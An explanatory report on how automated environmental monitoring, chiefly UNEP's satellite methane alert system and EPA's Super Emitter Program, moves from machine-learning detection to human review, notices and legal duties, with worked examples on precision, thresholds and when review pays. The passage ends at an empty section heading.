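# Oversight and accountability for automated environmental monitoring systems that trigger action

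## How an automated monitoring system gets from detection to action

Automated environmental monitoring is the continuous measurement of land, air, water or ground motion with instruments whose readings go to software before any person sees them. The instruments include satellites, seismometers, cameras, microphones and ordinary phones. Some systems only add to maps and archives. Others trigger action, such as a public warning, a letter to a company, an embargo on a farm, an insurance payment or the dispatch of a firefighting crew. *Using AI to Assess and Manage Environmental Risk* (Orenstein, 2025), a guide for public agencies, gives several examples. Bangladesh's environment department uses a neural network to find illegal brick kilns in satellite images, and its officers use the results to choose which to inspect. In Sri Lanka, acoustic sensors detect gunfire and park rangers are alerted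 through a mobile app. In the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, people who have registered get an automatic alert when elephants are near their village.

When a finding can trigger action, someone has to decide how certain it must be and whether a person should check it first. Someone also has to be accountable when it is wrong.

### From a satellite image to a repaired leak

On 22 June 2024, EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station, recorded a large methane plume over the Niger Delta. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) looks for such plumes and notifies governments and companies through its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS). UNEP's *Satellite Data to Methane Action* gives the timeline of what followed. Analysts checked older images and found methane at the same spot as early as December 2023. On 26 and 27 June, UNEP sent the location, size and possible sources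 of the emissions to the Nigerian government and to Eni, which then ran the suspected gas plant. Eni acknowledged the notice within 12 days. A few weeks later, it reported that a ring joint on a compressor unit had failed, and that it had shut down the compression station and replaced the joint. Later EMIT images showed no large plume, though a leak below the instrument's detection limit could remain.

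The stages are sensing, detection, threshold, review, action and contestation. In the sensing stage, an instrument records data. EMIT, for example, splits the light reflected from the ground into narrow wavelength bands, including those that methane absorbs.

Detection means that a sensor and its software have found that something has probably happened at a given place and time. MARS starts with a matched filter, a fixed formula that is not learned from data. The filter compares each pixel's spectrum with the known absorption pattern of methane and produces a single map of methane above the background level. In 2024 analysts still searched these maps largely by eye. In 2025 UNEP added a machine-learning step before the analysts' review. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García et al., 2025) describes five neural networks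 trained on plumes outlined by hand. Each network reads the methane map together with an ordinary colour image and gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and the software averages the five scores. This version of the system helped to stop a leak at an oil field in Libya, where wind had blown out a flare and the company relit it on 6 June 2025.

An escalation threshold is the value at which a finding moves to the next stage. In an analysis of MARS's daily work, Růžička and colleagues drew a candidate plume wherever a machine-learning score passed 0.4, a fixed number that people picked. Some systems need no machine learning. For example, an insurance contract can pay out when the measured wind passes a stated speed. This kind of rule is a trigger, which people set in advance so that a detection or forecast starts an action.

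The next step is review. At least two analysts verify every plume in the MARS archive, and a third must confirm it before UNEP notifies anyone. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UNEP press release, analysts still check every detection that the software flags before a notice goes out. This is review before action, where nothing follows from a finding until a person confirms it. Under review after action, the system acts first, and people then examine, cancel or correct what it did. Earthquake warnings to phones work this way because the shaking would arrive before a person could finish reviewing the alert.

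An alert is a detection that the operator (the body that runs the monitoring system) passes to someone who may act on it. In the Nigerian case, UNEP sent the alert and Eni acted on it. UNEP lets those it notifies decide how to respond. Only 13% of the UN's satellite methane alerts lead to any response from the governments or companies responsible, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026).

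Contestation allows an affected person to challenge a finding and have its effects reversed. It matters a great deal to a farmer who cannot sell crops from embargoed land, but hardly at all to a company that receives a notice with no penalty of its own, since a company that disagrees can reply to the notice or ignore it.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable body to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Software cannot carry this duty, so an organisation must carry it for every automated step. UNEP publishes its data and analyses 30 days after a detection, which lets outsiders check its work. This transparency does not make UNEP accountable to them, because they have no power over it if they find a mistake. The identifiable body can also change. Shortly after the repair in Nigeria, the plant passed to a company outside UNEP's voluntary partnership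 with the oil and gas industry, and UNEP could no longer send notices there directly.

### False alarms, missed events and precision

Suppose an agency monitors 1,000,000 parcels of land, and the owners of 10,000 of them (1%) have cleared forest illegally. The agency's detector correctly classifies 95% of the illegally cleared parcels and 95% of the lawful ones. It therefore flags 9,500 illegally cleared parcels. The other 500 are missed events, which are real events that met the criterion but produced no alert or action. The detector also flags 5% of the 990,000 lawful parcels, producing 49,500 false alarms, which are alerts for events that did not happen or did not meet the criterion. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 9,500 out of 59,000, or 16%. If the agency wrote to the owner of every flagged parcel, about five in six letters would go to people who had done nothing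 wrong.

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on the base rate, the share of parcels with an illegal clearing. If the base rate is 1%, the odds that a parcel has an illegal clearing are 1 to 99. A detector that flags 95% of illegal clearings and 5% of lawful parcels multiplies those odds by 19 when it flags a parcel. The odds become 19 to 99, which is a precision of 16%. With a base rate of 10%, the same detector would have a precision of 68%. A vendor's claim of "95% accuracy" is therefore close to useless to a buyer who does not know how rare illegal clearings are.

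The MARS networks show a similar drop. Růžička and colleagues first tested them on small image tiles, about half of which contained a plume, and 80% of the pixels the networks marked as methane were correct. They then ran the networks on 200 whole scenes, each roughly 75 kilometres across. The networks found 207 plumes, missed 104 and raised 1,501 false alarms, a precision of about 12%. The base rate does not explain the whole gap, because the first percentage counts pixels and the second counts plumes, and because whole scenes also contain cities, rivers and mountains that were rare in the training data.

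Precision in daily use is probably lower still, because plumes appear to be much rarer there than in the test set. The 200 test scenes held 311 plumes. In the first eleven months of operation, the software processed 25,024 scenes and analysts verified 2,851 plumes in them, about one for every nine scenes. Analysts do not check every scene completely, so the real number is higher, but it would have to be nearly fourteen times the verified count to match the rate in the test set.

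A figure of 12% is workable for a tool that points analysts to places worth checking, though it would be unacceptable for a system that issued fines by itself. The analyst keeps the good outlines in a scene and deletes the rest with one click. Using a simple cut-off on the methane map instead was worse, giving 79,273 false alarms on the same 200 scenes.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the agency puts its 59,000 flagged parcels through a second check that is also right 95% of the time and whose errors are independent of the first. The second check confirms 9,025 of the 9,500 illegal clearings and wrongly confirms 2,475 of the 49,500 false alarms, so precision rises to about 78%. It also rejects 475 illegal clearings that the detector had caught, which brings the total missed to 975. Checking alerts cannot recover the clearings that the detector missed, because only flagged parcels are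 checked.

The rise in precision from 16% to 78% depends entirely on the two checks making unrelated errors. Suppose a fifth of the false alarms have a cause that produces an error in both checks, such as lawful clearing that looks like illegal clearing from above. The second check then wrongly confirms all 9,900 of those parcels, along with 5% of the other 39,600, and precision rises to only 43%. If the second check makes all the same mistakes as the first, precision stays at 16%.

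Shared causes of error are common in real systems, including MARS. Roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and desert dunes can all resemble methane in a matched-filter map, because some surface materials have a similar spectrum. The neural networks take that map as their input, and the analysts who check the networks look primarily at the same map. Analysts at the same observatory also drew the outlines from which the networks learned, so the networks can learn the analysts' habitual errors, which then look right to the reviewer. The published test can miss the same errors because it scores the networks against those analysts' labels.

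Adding more software of the same kind has limited benefit. A single network raised an average of 3,565 false alarms across the 200 scenes, and the five together raised 1,501, a cut of 58%. The second check in the land example removes 95%. The comparison is rough, because averaging five scores differs from running five checks in a row. The gain is modest because the five networks share one design and one set of training data. They differ in their random starting values and in the chance elements of training.

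A check is more independent when it uses information that the earlier stage did not have. MARS analysts can consult maps of known oil and gas installations, wind data, and earlier and later images of the same place, some of them from other satellites. Comparing images helps distinguish a plume from a dune, because the dune stays in place while the plume changes with the wind and stops when the leak does. The best check in the Nigerian case was Eni's inspection of its own equipment, which did not rely on satellite data, although it came only after the notice.

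### How probable is probable enough

Take *p* as the probability that an alert is true. For a batch of similar alerts it equals their precision. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true alert, compared with doing nothing, and *F* the harm of acting on a false one. Acting yields *pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and doing nothing yields zero. So the operator should act when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *B*).

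The probability threshold for acting is one half when harm and benefit are equal, and one tenth when the benefit is nine times the harm. A missed event needs no separate term because the calculation already includes the benefit lost by not acting.

In the land example, a single check gives a 16% chance that the clearing is real. An embargo at that point makes sense only if stopping a real clearing is worth more than about five times the harm to an innocent owner. If the benefit and the harm are equal, the chance must be above 50%, and whether an embargo is defensible can depend on whether the checks are independent. Two independent checks raise the chance to 78%, but two checks that share a fifth of their false alarms raise it only to 43%.

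Weather forecasters call this rule the cost-loss model, and it dates back to the 1920s. Richardson (2003), in *Predictability and economic value*, a lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, derives it for someone who can pay a cost *C* to avoid a possible loss *L*. Protection costs *C* whatever the weather, while going without it costs *pL* on average, so the person should protect when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. A false alarm wastes the cost of protection, so *F* = *C*. A true alarm saves the loss minus that cost, so *B* = *L* − *C*. *F* + *B* therefore equals *L*, and *F*/(*F* + *B*) equals *C*/*L*.

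The ratios that Richardson gathered from earlier studies are low: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for fuel loading of aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 benefits from covering the fruit at a 4% chance of rain, even though 96 of 100 such days will stay dry. A long run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is badly set.

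The same lecture shows that a single threshold can help some users and be useless to others. With a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead, users with a ratio near 0.3 gained up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each could choose their own threshold. An agency that embargoes land or warns a whole region, however, must choose one threshold for everybody.

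Some of the cost-loss model's assumptions fit environmental monitoring badly. The model needs reliable probabilities, meaning that events with a forecast of 30% happen about 30% of the time. A neural network's raw scores are not guaranteed to be reliable in this sense, and Růžička and colleagues found their single networks overconfident on unfamiliar terrain. False alarms also have lasting effects, and *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty to the calculation for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. The most awkward assumption is that the same person bears the cost and suffers the loss. This is true of the raisin grower, but under a land embargo the innocent owner bears *F* while the public receives the benefit *B*. No formula can settle how much harm to innocent owners is acceptable for a given public benefit.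 Whoever sets the threshold decides this, often without putting it in those terms, so somebody should be accountable for that decision.

### When a person should look first

Review before action changes the sum in three ways. The reviewer removes a share *r* of the false alarms. A share *d* of the benefit disappears, partly because action comes later and partly because the reviewer wrongly rejects some true alerts. And each review costs *c*. The average result for each alert is then

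*p*(1 − *d*)*B* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*F* − *c*.

Subtract the result of acting at once, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*F*, and what remains is the condition under which review pays:

(1 − *p*)*rF* > *pdB* + *c*.

The condition compares review with immediate action. Its left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and its right side is the benefit lost through review plus the cost of review. If immediate action would do more harm than good, review must also be better than doing nothing, which means that the longer expression above must be greater than zero.

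A methane notice is a slow case. In Nigeria, four days passed between the image and the first letter, at a site that had been leaking for months. At the plant's average rate of 4.5 tonnes an hour, about 430 tonnes escaped in those four days. The delay was still short compared with repairs, which Baker, in *Canada plugs ‘major source’ of methane emissions from oil and gas field*, says take one to eight months in many cases and sometimes over a year. An earthquake warning is a fast case. If it gives fifteen seconds of notice and a person takes ten to check it, most of the benefit is lost. The table works through both cases with illustrative numbers, except for the 12% in the slow case, which comes from the test of the MARS networks. Benefit, harm and the reviewer's skill are the same in both columns, to show the effects of precision and delay.

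| | Slow case: methane notice | Fast case: earthquake warning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the alert is true, *p* | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Benefit *B* and harm *F* | 100 and 20 | 100 and 20 |
| Share of false alarms removed, *r* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of benefit lost, *d* | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Cost of review, *c* | 1 | 1 |
| Harm prevented, (1 − *p*)*rF* | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Benefit lost plus cost, *pdB* + *c* | 1.6 | 64 |
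| Better course | Review first | Act first |

In the slow case, sending notices immediately would do slightly more harm than good (an average of −5.6 per alert), while reviewing alerts first would produce an average gain of 8.6. In the fast case, immediate notices would be better than review even if the reviewer made no mistakes and worked for free. With the reviewer in the table, reviewing first would make sense in the fast case only if the harm of a false warning exceeded 710, seven times the benefit of a true one.

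The choice between review and immediate action also depends on precision, not just speed. If the fast case had the slow case's poor precision, with *p* at 0.12, review would prevent 15.8 in harm, compared with 9.4 for lost benefit and cost. Review would again be better than immediate action, even though it would lose 70% of the benefit. With these numbers, a warning system can skip the reviewer only when more than about 19% of its warnings are true.

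An operator also doesn't have to treat all alerts alike, because *p* differs from one alert to the next. With the slow column's other values, an alert with a probability below about 3% is not worth a reviewer's time, one between 3% and 74% should go to a reviewer, and one above 74% can go out unchecked. With the fast column's values, only alerts between 9% and 19% should go to a reviewer. A rule that sends every alert to a reviewer, or none, is simpler to explain and audit, but it gives up some of the gain.

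Review can also become too much work for people to do unaided. According to Orenstein, Romania issues more than 400,000 permits for timber transport each month, requires four photographs of each load, and has 200 reviewers. That makes more than 1.6 million photographs a month, or more than 8,000 per reviewer. Reviewers with this workload can glance at each picture, which lowers *r*, or let the lorries queue, which raises *d*. The government introduced software that can process a month's permits in three days. UNEP kept its analysts and gave them software that, according to UNRIC, lets each one process 12 to 15 times more data. Putting the likeliest plumes first in the queue also helps, because an analyst who runs out of time will have left only the least likely ones unreviewed.

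Operators take *r* for granted more easily than any other quantity in the condition. The 0.90 in the table is a guess, and a reviewer who works from the same image as the software, under the same time pressure every day, may fall well short of it.

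## The UN's satellite methane alerts

UNEP can use MARS to notify a government or company of a methane leak, but it has no power to make either of them repair it. A mistaken notice does limited harm, since it wastes an engineer's visit and UNEP loses some credibility. When nobody acts on a correct notice, the leak continues. Most of UNEP's safeguards are meant to prevent mistaken notices, although 87% of its notices get no response.

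### From a satellite pass to a notice

MARS draws on more than 35 satellites, according to Carbon Mapper (2026), an organisation that agreed in June 2026 to supply it with more data. Some, such as Sentinel-2 and Landsat, pass over often and have long archives, but they record only a few broad bands of light, so methane is hard to pick out over dark, vegetated or built-up land. Imaging spectrometers such as EMIT, Germany's EnMAP and Italy's PRISMA record many narrow bands, so they can find smaller plumes over such land.

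EMIT records all the land it passes over, whereas EnMAP and PRISMA record only places that someone has requested. Růžička and colleagues point out that manual requests miss many leaks. People therefore decide part of what MARS can find before any software runs. Carbon Mapper's data come from the Tanager satellite, which can trace leaks as small as 100 kg an hour to their source, but MARS will receive these data only for selected jurisdictions.

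The software takes under three minutes to process an EMIT scene on a laptop: about 130 seconds to download it, 20 to compute the methane map and roughly 8 to run all five networks. Each network is a U-Net, a design that condenses an image to recognise large shapes and then expands it again to score every pixel. The EMIT dataset used to develop them holds 3,806 plumes and 5,965 places that analysts had checked and found clear. Computing the methane map with a matched filter that uses a wider range of wavelengths raised the networks' F1 score, which combines precision with the share of plume pixels found, from 54 to 63 out of 100. Using networks up to seven times larger did not raise it further.

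The team also left out wind and location data, which would have cut false alarms. In the 200-scene test, networks given this data raised 2,403 false alarms on average, against 3,565 for networks without it. But they also found fewer plumes (191 against 213), and the team worried most that a network given coordinates might memorise where leaks had occurred before and do badly in new places. UNEP accepted more false alarms to improve its chance of finding leaks at unfamiliar sites.

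Maps and wind data help analysts verify a plume and trace it to a source. If their high-resolution photograph of the site is out of date, the satellite's colour image may show newer equipment. Once the review is complete, UNEP can notify the government and the company.

The company may be hard to reach if, like the Nigerian plant's new owner, it does not belong to UNEP's voluntary partnership, the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0. In November 2026 the partnership had 164 member companies, which accounted for 43% of global oil and gas production, according to a UNEP release published in Business News This Week as *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). The companies that account for the other 57% presumably either hear of a leak through their government or do not hear of it.

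UNEP releases data after 30 days, and the team has also published its images, network weights and code. Outsiders can therefore rerun the software and see what it flags, but they cannot reproduce the analysts' decisions, which determine who gets a notice.

### Eleven months of live use

The table shows what had happened to the networks' flags after eleven months of daily use.

| | EMIT | EnMAP | PRISMA | Total |
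|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes processed | 15,968 | 7,478 | 1,578 | 25,024 |
| Flags confirmed as plumes | 1,990 | 659 | 202 | 2,851 |
| Flags rejected as false alarms | 12,469 | 14,066 | 2,203 | 28,738 |
| Flags not yet reviewed | 81,900 | 18,507 | 12,371 | 112,778 |
| Plumes that only analysts found | 707 | 248 | 121 | 1,076 |
| Plumes notified | 642 | 120 | 72 | 834 |

Real plumes made up 9% of the flags that analysts had confirmed or dismissed. The share was 14% for EMIT, slightly better than the 12% in the test, and under 5% for EnMAP. The networks had been trained on EMIT images, and UNEP first applied them to the other two satellites without retraining. All these shares may be too high, because an analyst can confirm one plume without dismissing the false alarms elsewhere in the scene.

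Analysts had not yet reviewed 78% of the flags. Notices go out only after review, so a real plume in the backlog gets no notice. If the backlog contained no real plumes, precision would be about 2%. If 9% of it were real, it would contain some 10,000 plumes. The number is probably well below that, since analysts are likely to confirm the obvious plumes first, but it will remain unknown until the backlog is reviewed.

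The networks caught 73% of the plumes that analysts eventually verified. They did worse on coal mines (63%) than on oil and gas sites (79%), partly because many mines are in mountains, where plumes take different shapes, and partly because the training data included fewer of them. The plumes they missed tended to be smaller. These percentages exclude leaks that both the software and the analysts missed.

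UNEP sent notifications for 834 of the 2,851 verified plumes, or 29%. Růžička and colleagues do not explain the gap. The third confirmation must remove some plumes, and UNEP may lack a contact for others. Coal mines probably account for part of the gap too. They produced 1,005 of the verified plumes, and during those months UNEP was surveying coal-mine emissions for a programme on steel, so it could use those plumes in the survey without notifying anyone. Combining several plumes in one letter would not explain the gap, because both figures count plumes.

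The age of the images may matter too, because a notice about an old plume is of little use to a repair crew. UNEP took in EnMAP scenes in large batches, and only 18% of the verified EnMAP plumes led to a notice, compared with 32% for EMIT and 36% for PRISMA. These rates are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. UNEP could settle the question by publishing a reason each time it sends no notice for a verified plume.

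### Software as the first reviewer

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs EMIT, keeps its own catalogue of methane plumes, separate from MARS. Three people review each entry. The first searches the day's methane maps and outlines plumes, the second compares the outlined plumes with earlier images, and the third decides whether to publish them. In some cases more than a month passed before anyone looked at an image. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic "Reviewer 0" that goes through every new image before the human reviewers do.

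Reviewer 0 uses the MARS networks to outline possible plumes and then applies a physical check that involves no machine learning. The software picks 40 points inside the outline and pairs each with similar ground just outside it. It then divides the light from each inner point by the light from its outer match, which largely cancels the effect of the ground and leaves that of the gas. Finally, it measures how far the result differs from methane's known absorption pattern. This check uses spectral detail that the methane map leaves out.

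The team chose the escalation threshold, an error of 0.3, using 3,175 scenes in which every candidate below it overlapped a plume that analysts already knew about. Since 1 January 2026, the system has sent the analysts each day's candidates below that threshold. In three months it processed 7,976 scenes and sent 46 alerts. The analysts judged 43 of them correct (a precision of 93%), one incorrect and two unclear.

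At this level of precision, the system misses many events. It found one plume for every 185 scenes, while MARS verified one for every eight EMIT scenes. The two did not process the same scenes, but much of the difference probably comes from the strict threshold, which favours large plumes with a clear signal.

The threshold had no known errors in the scenes used to choose it, but a threshold chosen this way will usually do a little worse on other scenes. In a harder test, a search of images from 2024 and 2025, it produced 646 detections. NASA had already published 366 of them as plumes, and manual inspection confirmed another 157, so 81% had solid support. Reviewers rejected 62, some for lack of evidence rather than because they were clearly false, and the other 61 remained unresolved.

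The 157 new plumes were large, but human reviewers had left them out of the catalogue. Růžička and colleagues estimate that the manual process may have missed at least a quarter of such plumes. They suspect confirmation bias, since a reviewer is more likely to accept an ambiguous shape when there is a gas plant underneath. Reviewers are likely to reject an apparent plume in wilderness, although a pipeline can leak there and an old base map may not show a new well. Some of the omitted plumes were in cloudy parts of South East Asia, and others were in Australia, where quarries and mines often cause false alarms. Human review had removed real plumes along with false alarms, and nobody had measured how many real ones were lost until the software searched the archive.

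*Global monitoring of methane point sources* offers a second view of the same catalogue.

In 20,000 scenes where NASA expected few plumes, the automatic detector described in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) made 355 detections that were probably real. A spectral check could not confirm another 1,158, or about 0.07 per scene. The MARS networks averaged 7.5 false alarms per scene in their test. However, half of those scenes contained plumes, and many were near industrial sites, where other features often look like plumes.

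Reviewer 0 has shortened the wait to about a day in good conditions, although moving data from the space station to NASA's archive can still take a week or more. On 24 February 2026 it flagged a very large leak that EMIT had recorded three days earlier. NASA told the MARS team and Carbon Mapper the same day. Carbon Mapper scheduled a Tanager pass for 27 February, and that pass showed no plume.

Under the illustrative numbers used earlier for a methane notice, an alert could go out unchecked if it was more than 74% likely to be true. Reviewer 0's alerts meet that threshold, so NASA could in principle send them straight to companies, but it would gain very little. Checking the alerts and outlining the plumes takes analysts about 13 minutes a day, compared with at least an hour for a fully manual search. Even for a planned NASA instrument with 35 times EMIT's coverage, the same checks would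 take one person about seven and a half hours a day, while a manual search would need at least five people working continuously.

### Tests with known releases

Nearly all of these figures depend on people's judgement of images. In a controlled release, researchers open a valve themselves, so they know whether gas was flowing.

Stanford University researchers ran the largest such test in 2025 in Casa Grande, Arizona. They released methane 481 times as 11 government, non-profit and commercial satellites passed overhead (Heath, 2026, *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test*). Fifteen teams from nine countries independently judged whether each image showed a plume and how much gas was escaping, and the researchers compared their answers with the known releases. With few clouds and moderate wind, the satellites reliably detected releases of about 50 to 200 kg an hour.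 The Nigerian plant emitted 4,500 kg an hour on average, so satellites should easily detect a leak of that size on a clear day.

Teams using sensors built for methane were right 92% to 100% of the time, compared with 62% to 88% for teams using instruments designed for other purposes, according to Global Science's *Lo sguardo acuto dei satelliti sulle emissioni di metano*. The satellites tested included Sentinel-2 and Landsat, whose images MARS also uses. The researchers also tried AI tools on the data and found shortcomings that they expect further training to fix. These shortcomings are a reason to keep analysts in the process for now.

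An earlier, smaller test by Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues counted missed plumes and false alarms separately, which a single accuracy figure does not do. Six teams analysed images from nine satellites without knowing when gas was flowing. They detected 46 releases, missed 41, and reported no false plumes in the 34 cases where there was no release. Zero errors in 34 cases is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%, which would be far too high for software scanning thousands of mostly empty scenes.

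In a blind test at a TotalEnergies site in France, McManemin, Juéry and colleagues found false-positive rates between 0% and 11% for eight commercial systems, but these included drones and ground monitors as well as satellites. The systems also tended to underestimate how much gas was escaping. Because MARS has to search whole scenes full of roads, dunes and solar panels, rather than check for a plume at one known site as in this test, its false-alarm rate has to come from its own operations.

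### What happens after an alert

By mid-2026 UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries and counted more than 40 verified repairs. By November, 46 sources in 13 countries had been dealt with. One leaking source can produce many plumes and many alerts, so the ratio of repairs to alerts, which is below 1%, doesn't measure how often alerts work.

Some repairs were fast. In Oman, the company traced emissions to a faulty valve and a leaking flowline and fixed both within 48 hours of the notice. At an offshore complex in Azerbaijan, the company installed pipes to recover gas from two sources within weeks and promised to deal with the rest over the following months. UNEP uses later satellite images and company reports to check that the emissions have stopped.

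The Algerian repair shows how much a single alert can achieve. The leak had persisted for decades, and Global Issues compares the benefit of stopping it to taking half a million cars off the road each year. UNEP's November release equates 125,000 tonnes of methane with nearly 2.5 million cars driven for a year, or about 50 kg per car. If the same conversion applies, the Algerian leak released about 25,000 tonnes a year, close to three tonnes an hour. About 270 tonnes would have escaped during a four-day review like the one in the Nigerian case, compared with 250,000 tonnes over a decade without repair. Once MARS existed, faster detection would have made almost no difference to the total, and sending a crew to repair the leak mattered much more.

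UNEP's target is for countries to respond to 80% of major leaks by 2030. A response means that the causes are "investigated and put on a path to mitigation", according to the June release *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (Pollution Online, 2026). A country could therefore meet the target with a credible plan for a leak it has not yet repaired.

Ten countries had reached the target response rate of 80% in June 2026. Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya have reached it since, and UNEP's November total was 13, including nine countries at 100%. These figures are consistent with a global response rate of 13% if the countries that respond receive few alerts. If the June figures cover the same period, the ten countries can have received at most 16% of all alerts, because responses to 80% of a larger share would push the global rate above 13%. More countries could meet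 the target while most alerts still went unanswered. The share of all alerts that get a response, and the share of sources repaired, would be better measures of progress.

### Who answers for a leak that nobody repairs

Turkmenistan received 192 alerts in a year and responded to about 20% of them, according to National Herald's *Turkmenistan begins fixing methane mega-leaks after years of scrutiny & criticism*. That rate is above the global average, even though the country had three of the six largest leaks MARS detected worldwide in six months. It has stopped eight leaks by repairing corroded pipelines, faulty wells and malfunctioning flares.

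Publicity seems to have helped. In 2023, satellite data showed that Turkmenistan had more very large methane leaks than any other country, and the attention encouraged its government to work with the UN and the European Union. That December, it joined the Global Methane Pledge, a voluntary agreement to cut emissions. The first repair after a MARS alert, to a single well, followed in November 2024, more than a year after the publicity. UNEP can apply little pressure other than public embarrassment.

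The reasons for ignoring an alert mostly have to be inferred. Turkmenistan's government and its state companies Turkmenoil and Turkmengaz did not reply when asked for comment. The country's infrastructure is old, and its gas reserves are so large that it may have little financial reason to prevent leaks. UNEP seems to see a lack of capacity as part of the problem, since its expanded programme, backed by Bloomberg Philanthropies, offers technical support, better access to data and help with investigations. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, takes a harder line: "With this capability, inaction is not an oversight – it is a choice". That criticism is fair to a national oil company that knows where a leak is and has the engineers to fix it, but less fair to an environment ministry with no inspectors or a company whose government never passed the notice on. Some companies may also have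 repaired a leak without telling UNEP, in which case the alert worked but still counts as unanswered.

The company that owns the equipment and the government that regulates it are responsible for the repair. MARS adds no body that can demand an explanation from either or penalise them for not responding, and that power has to come from national or regional law. UNEP, which has an unusual legal position as a UN body, is answerable for its own inaction on the 2,017 verified plumes in those eleven months that led to no notice, and on the flags that no analyst had opened.

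## Rules that attach legal duties to a satellite methane alert

UNEP cannot require a company to look for a leak, but a national regulator can. In March 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule that requires oil and gas companies to respond when an outsider detects a large methane leak from a distance. Under the rule's Super Emitter Program, a certified observer reports the leak to EPA, EPA checks the report and forwards it to the company, and the company has 15 days to investigate and reply. EPA has since postponed the programme until 22 January 2027. On 29 October 2026 EPA opened public comment on a proposal to abolish the programme, according to National Law Review (2026).

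### Which leaks count

The rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§60.5360b What is the purpose of this subpart?* (2025), defines a super-emitter event as a remotely detected and measured emission of at least 100 kg of methane an hour at or near an oil or gas facility. This trigger is fixed, but observers may use machine learning to find plumes if EPA approves their method. The threshold is close to the smallest leak that many satellites could reliably detect in the Stanford test.

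EPA planned to apply a stricter test in practice. EPA's *Super Emitter Form Logic*, a description of the programme's online forms, includes a check that the rate exceeds 100 kg an hour with about 98% certainty. If the measurement error follows a bell curve, that means the measured rate must exceed 100 by about two standard deviations. With *Q* for the measured rate and *σ* for the standard deviation, the condition is

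*Q* − 2*σ* ≥ 100.

To pass the check, the measured rate *Q* must be at least 167 kg an hour if *σ* is 20% of *Q*, and at least 250 kg an hour if *σ* is 30%. A leak of 150 kg an hour legally counts as a super-emitter event, but an accurate measurement of it would usually fail the check.

The rule tells EPA to forward a complete notice unless EPA finds the information wrong "to a reasonable degree of certainty". Under that standard, EPA should forward a borderline measurement, but the forms would stop it. The threshold for notifying a company about a leak is therefore set in an administrative document, which gets far less public attention than a regulation.

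### Who can report a leak

Anyone can apply to become a certified observer, which the rule calls a third-party notifier, except the site's owner or operator and the regulators. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a community group as an example, though the programme offers applicants no funding. Notifiers can use satellites, aircraft or mobile ground instruments.

EPA approves the method separately from the observer. EPA allows itself 90 days to check that an application for a method is complete and 270 days to decide on it. An observer's application must name an official who will certify the results, and explain how the observer will check its data, confirm where a plume came from, identify the site's owner and handle doubtful readings. The observer can start sending notices 15 days after approval, and must apply again if it changes its technology or its certifying official.

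Notifiers must also keep records of every survey, including those that led to no notice, and show them to EPA on request. EPA could use these records to check whether a notifier was reporting some companies' leaks and ignoring others'. But notifiers don't have to survey any particular gas field or report everything they find, so none of them is accountable when a leak goes unreported.

### From satellite pass to closure

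Suppose a satellite measures 400 kg of methane an hour at a compressor station, with a standard deviation of 100. Two standard deviations below the measurement is 200, so the notice passes EPA's check on the rate. The table gives invented dates for this case in the first column and the rule's limits in the last.

| Day | What happens | Limit in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The satellite records the plume | |
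| 9 | The notifier sends EPA a notice | Day 15 |
| 13 | EPA finishes its check, forwards the notice and publishes it without the company's name | None |
| 17 | The company begins to investigate | 5 days after receiving the notice (day 18) |
| 28 | The company reports a leaking valve and a plan to repair it | 15 days after receiving the notice (day 28) |
| 35 | The company stops the leak | See below |
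| 42 | The company reports when the leak ended | 5 business days after the end |

The notice on day 9 must give the notifier's number, the date of detection, the coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 metres), the method, supporting images, and the emission rate with its uncertainty. It must also name the owner or operator of any oil or gas facility within 50 metres. The notifier's official signs a statement that the notice is "true, accurate, and complete".

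EPA will not review a notice or pass it on if it misses the 15-day limit. UNEP's first letter about the Nigerian plant went out after four days and would have qualified, but some EMIT images were not reviewed at NASA for over a month and would have been too late. EPA has no deadline of its own. It takes four days in this example, but it could take much longer without breaking the rule.

After receiving the notice, the company can review maintenance records, flare data and recent leak surveys, or screen the whole site with an infrared camera or another approved method. These steps are optional if it finds the source. If it does not, it must certify that it has completed every applicable step and that its regulated equipment is not the source. The company's official signs a declaration that warns of fines and imprisonment for knowingly false statements. The notifier's declaration does not include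 this warning.

The programme sets no date by which the emissions must stop. If the source is an ordinary component leak at a regulated site, as in this example, the general repair rules and their deadlines apply. Otherwise the company proposes its own end date. Harvard EELP's *Quick Takes* explains that EPA relied on section 114 of the Clean Air Act to make companies investigate, and on section 111 to make them fix a source, but only if it resulted from equipment failure rather than normal operation. The owner of unregulated equipment must therefore answer a notice but may not have to repair anything.

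If the rate stays constant, 336 tonnes of methane escape in the 35 days, including 125 tonnes before the company hears of the leak. The case ends when the company states when the leak stopped. Neither EPA nor the notifier has to check this statement with another image, whereas UNEP does so after a reported repair. A new satellite pass could still lead to a new notice.

A company that ignores the notice breaks the rule. EPA publishes a company's name once the company's report confirms that the site belongs to it. If no report arrives by the deadline, EPA intends to publish the name it reasonably believes to be correct.

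### Disputing a notice

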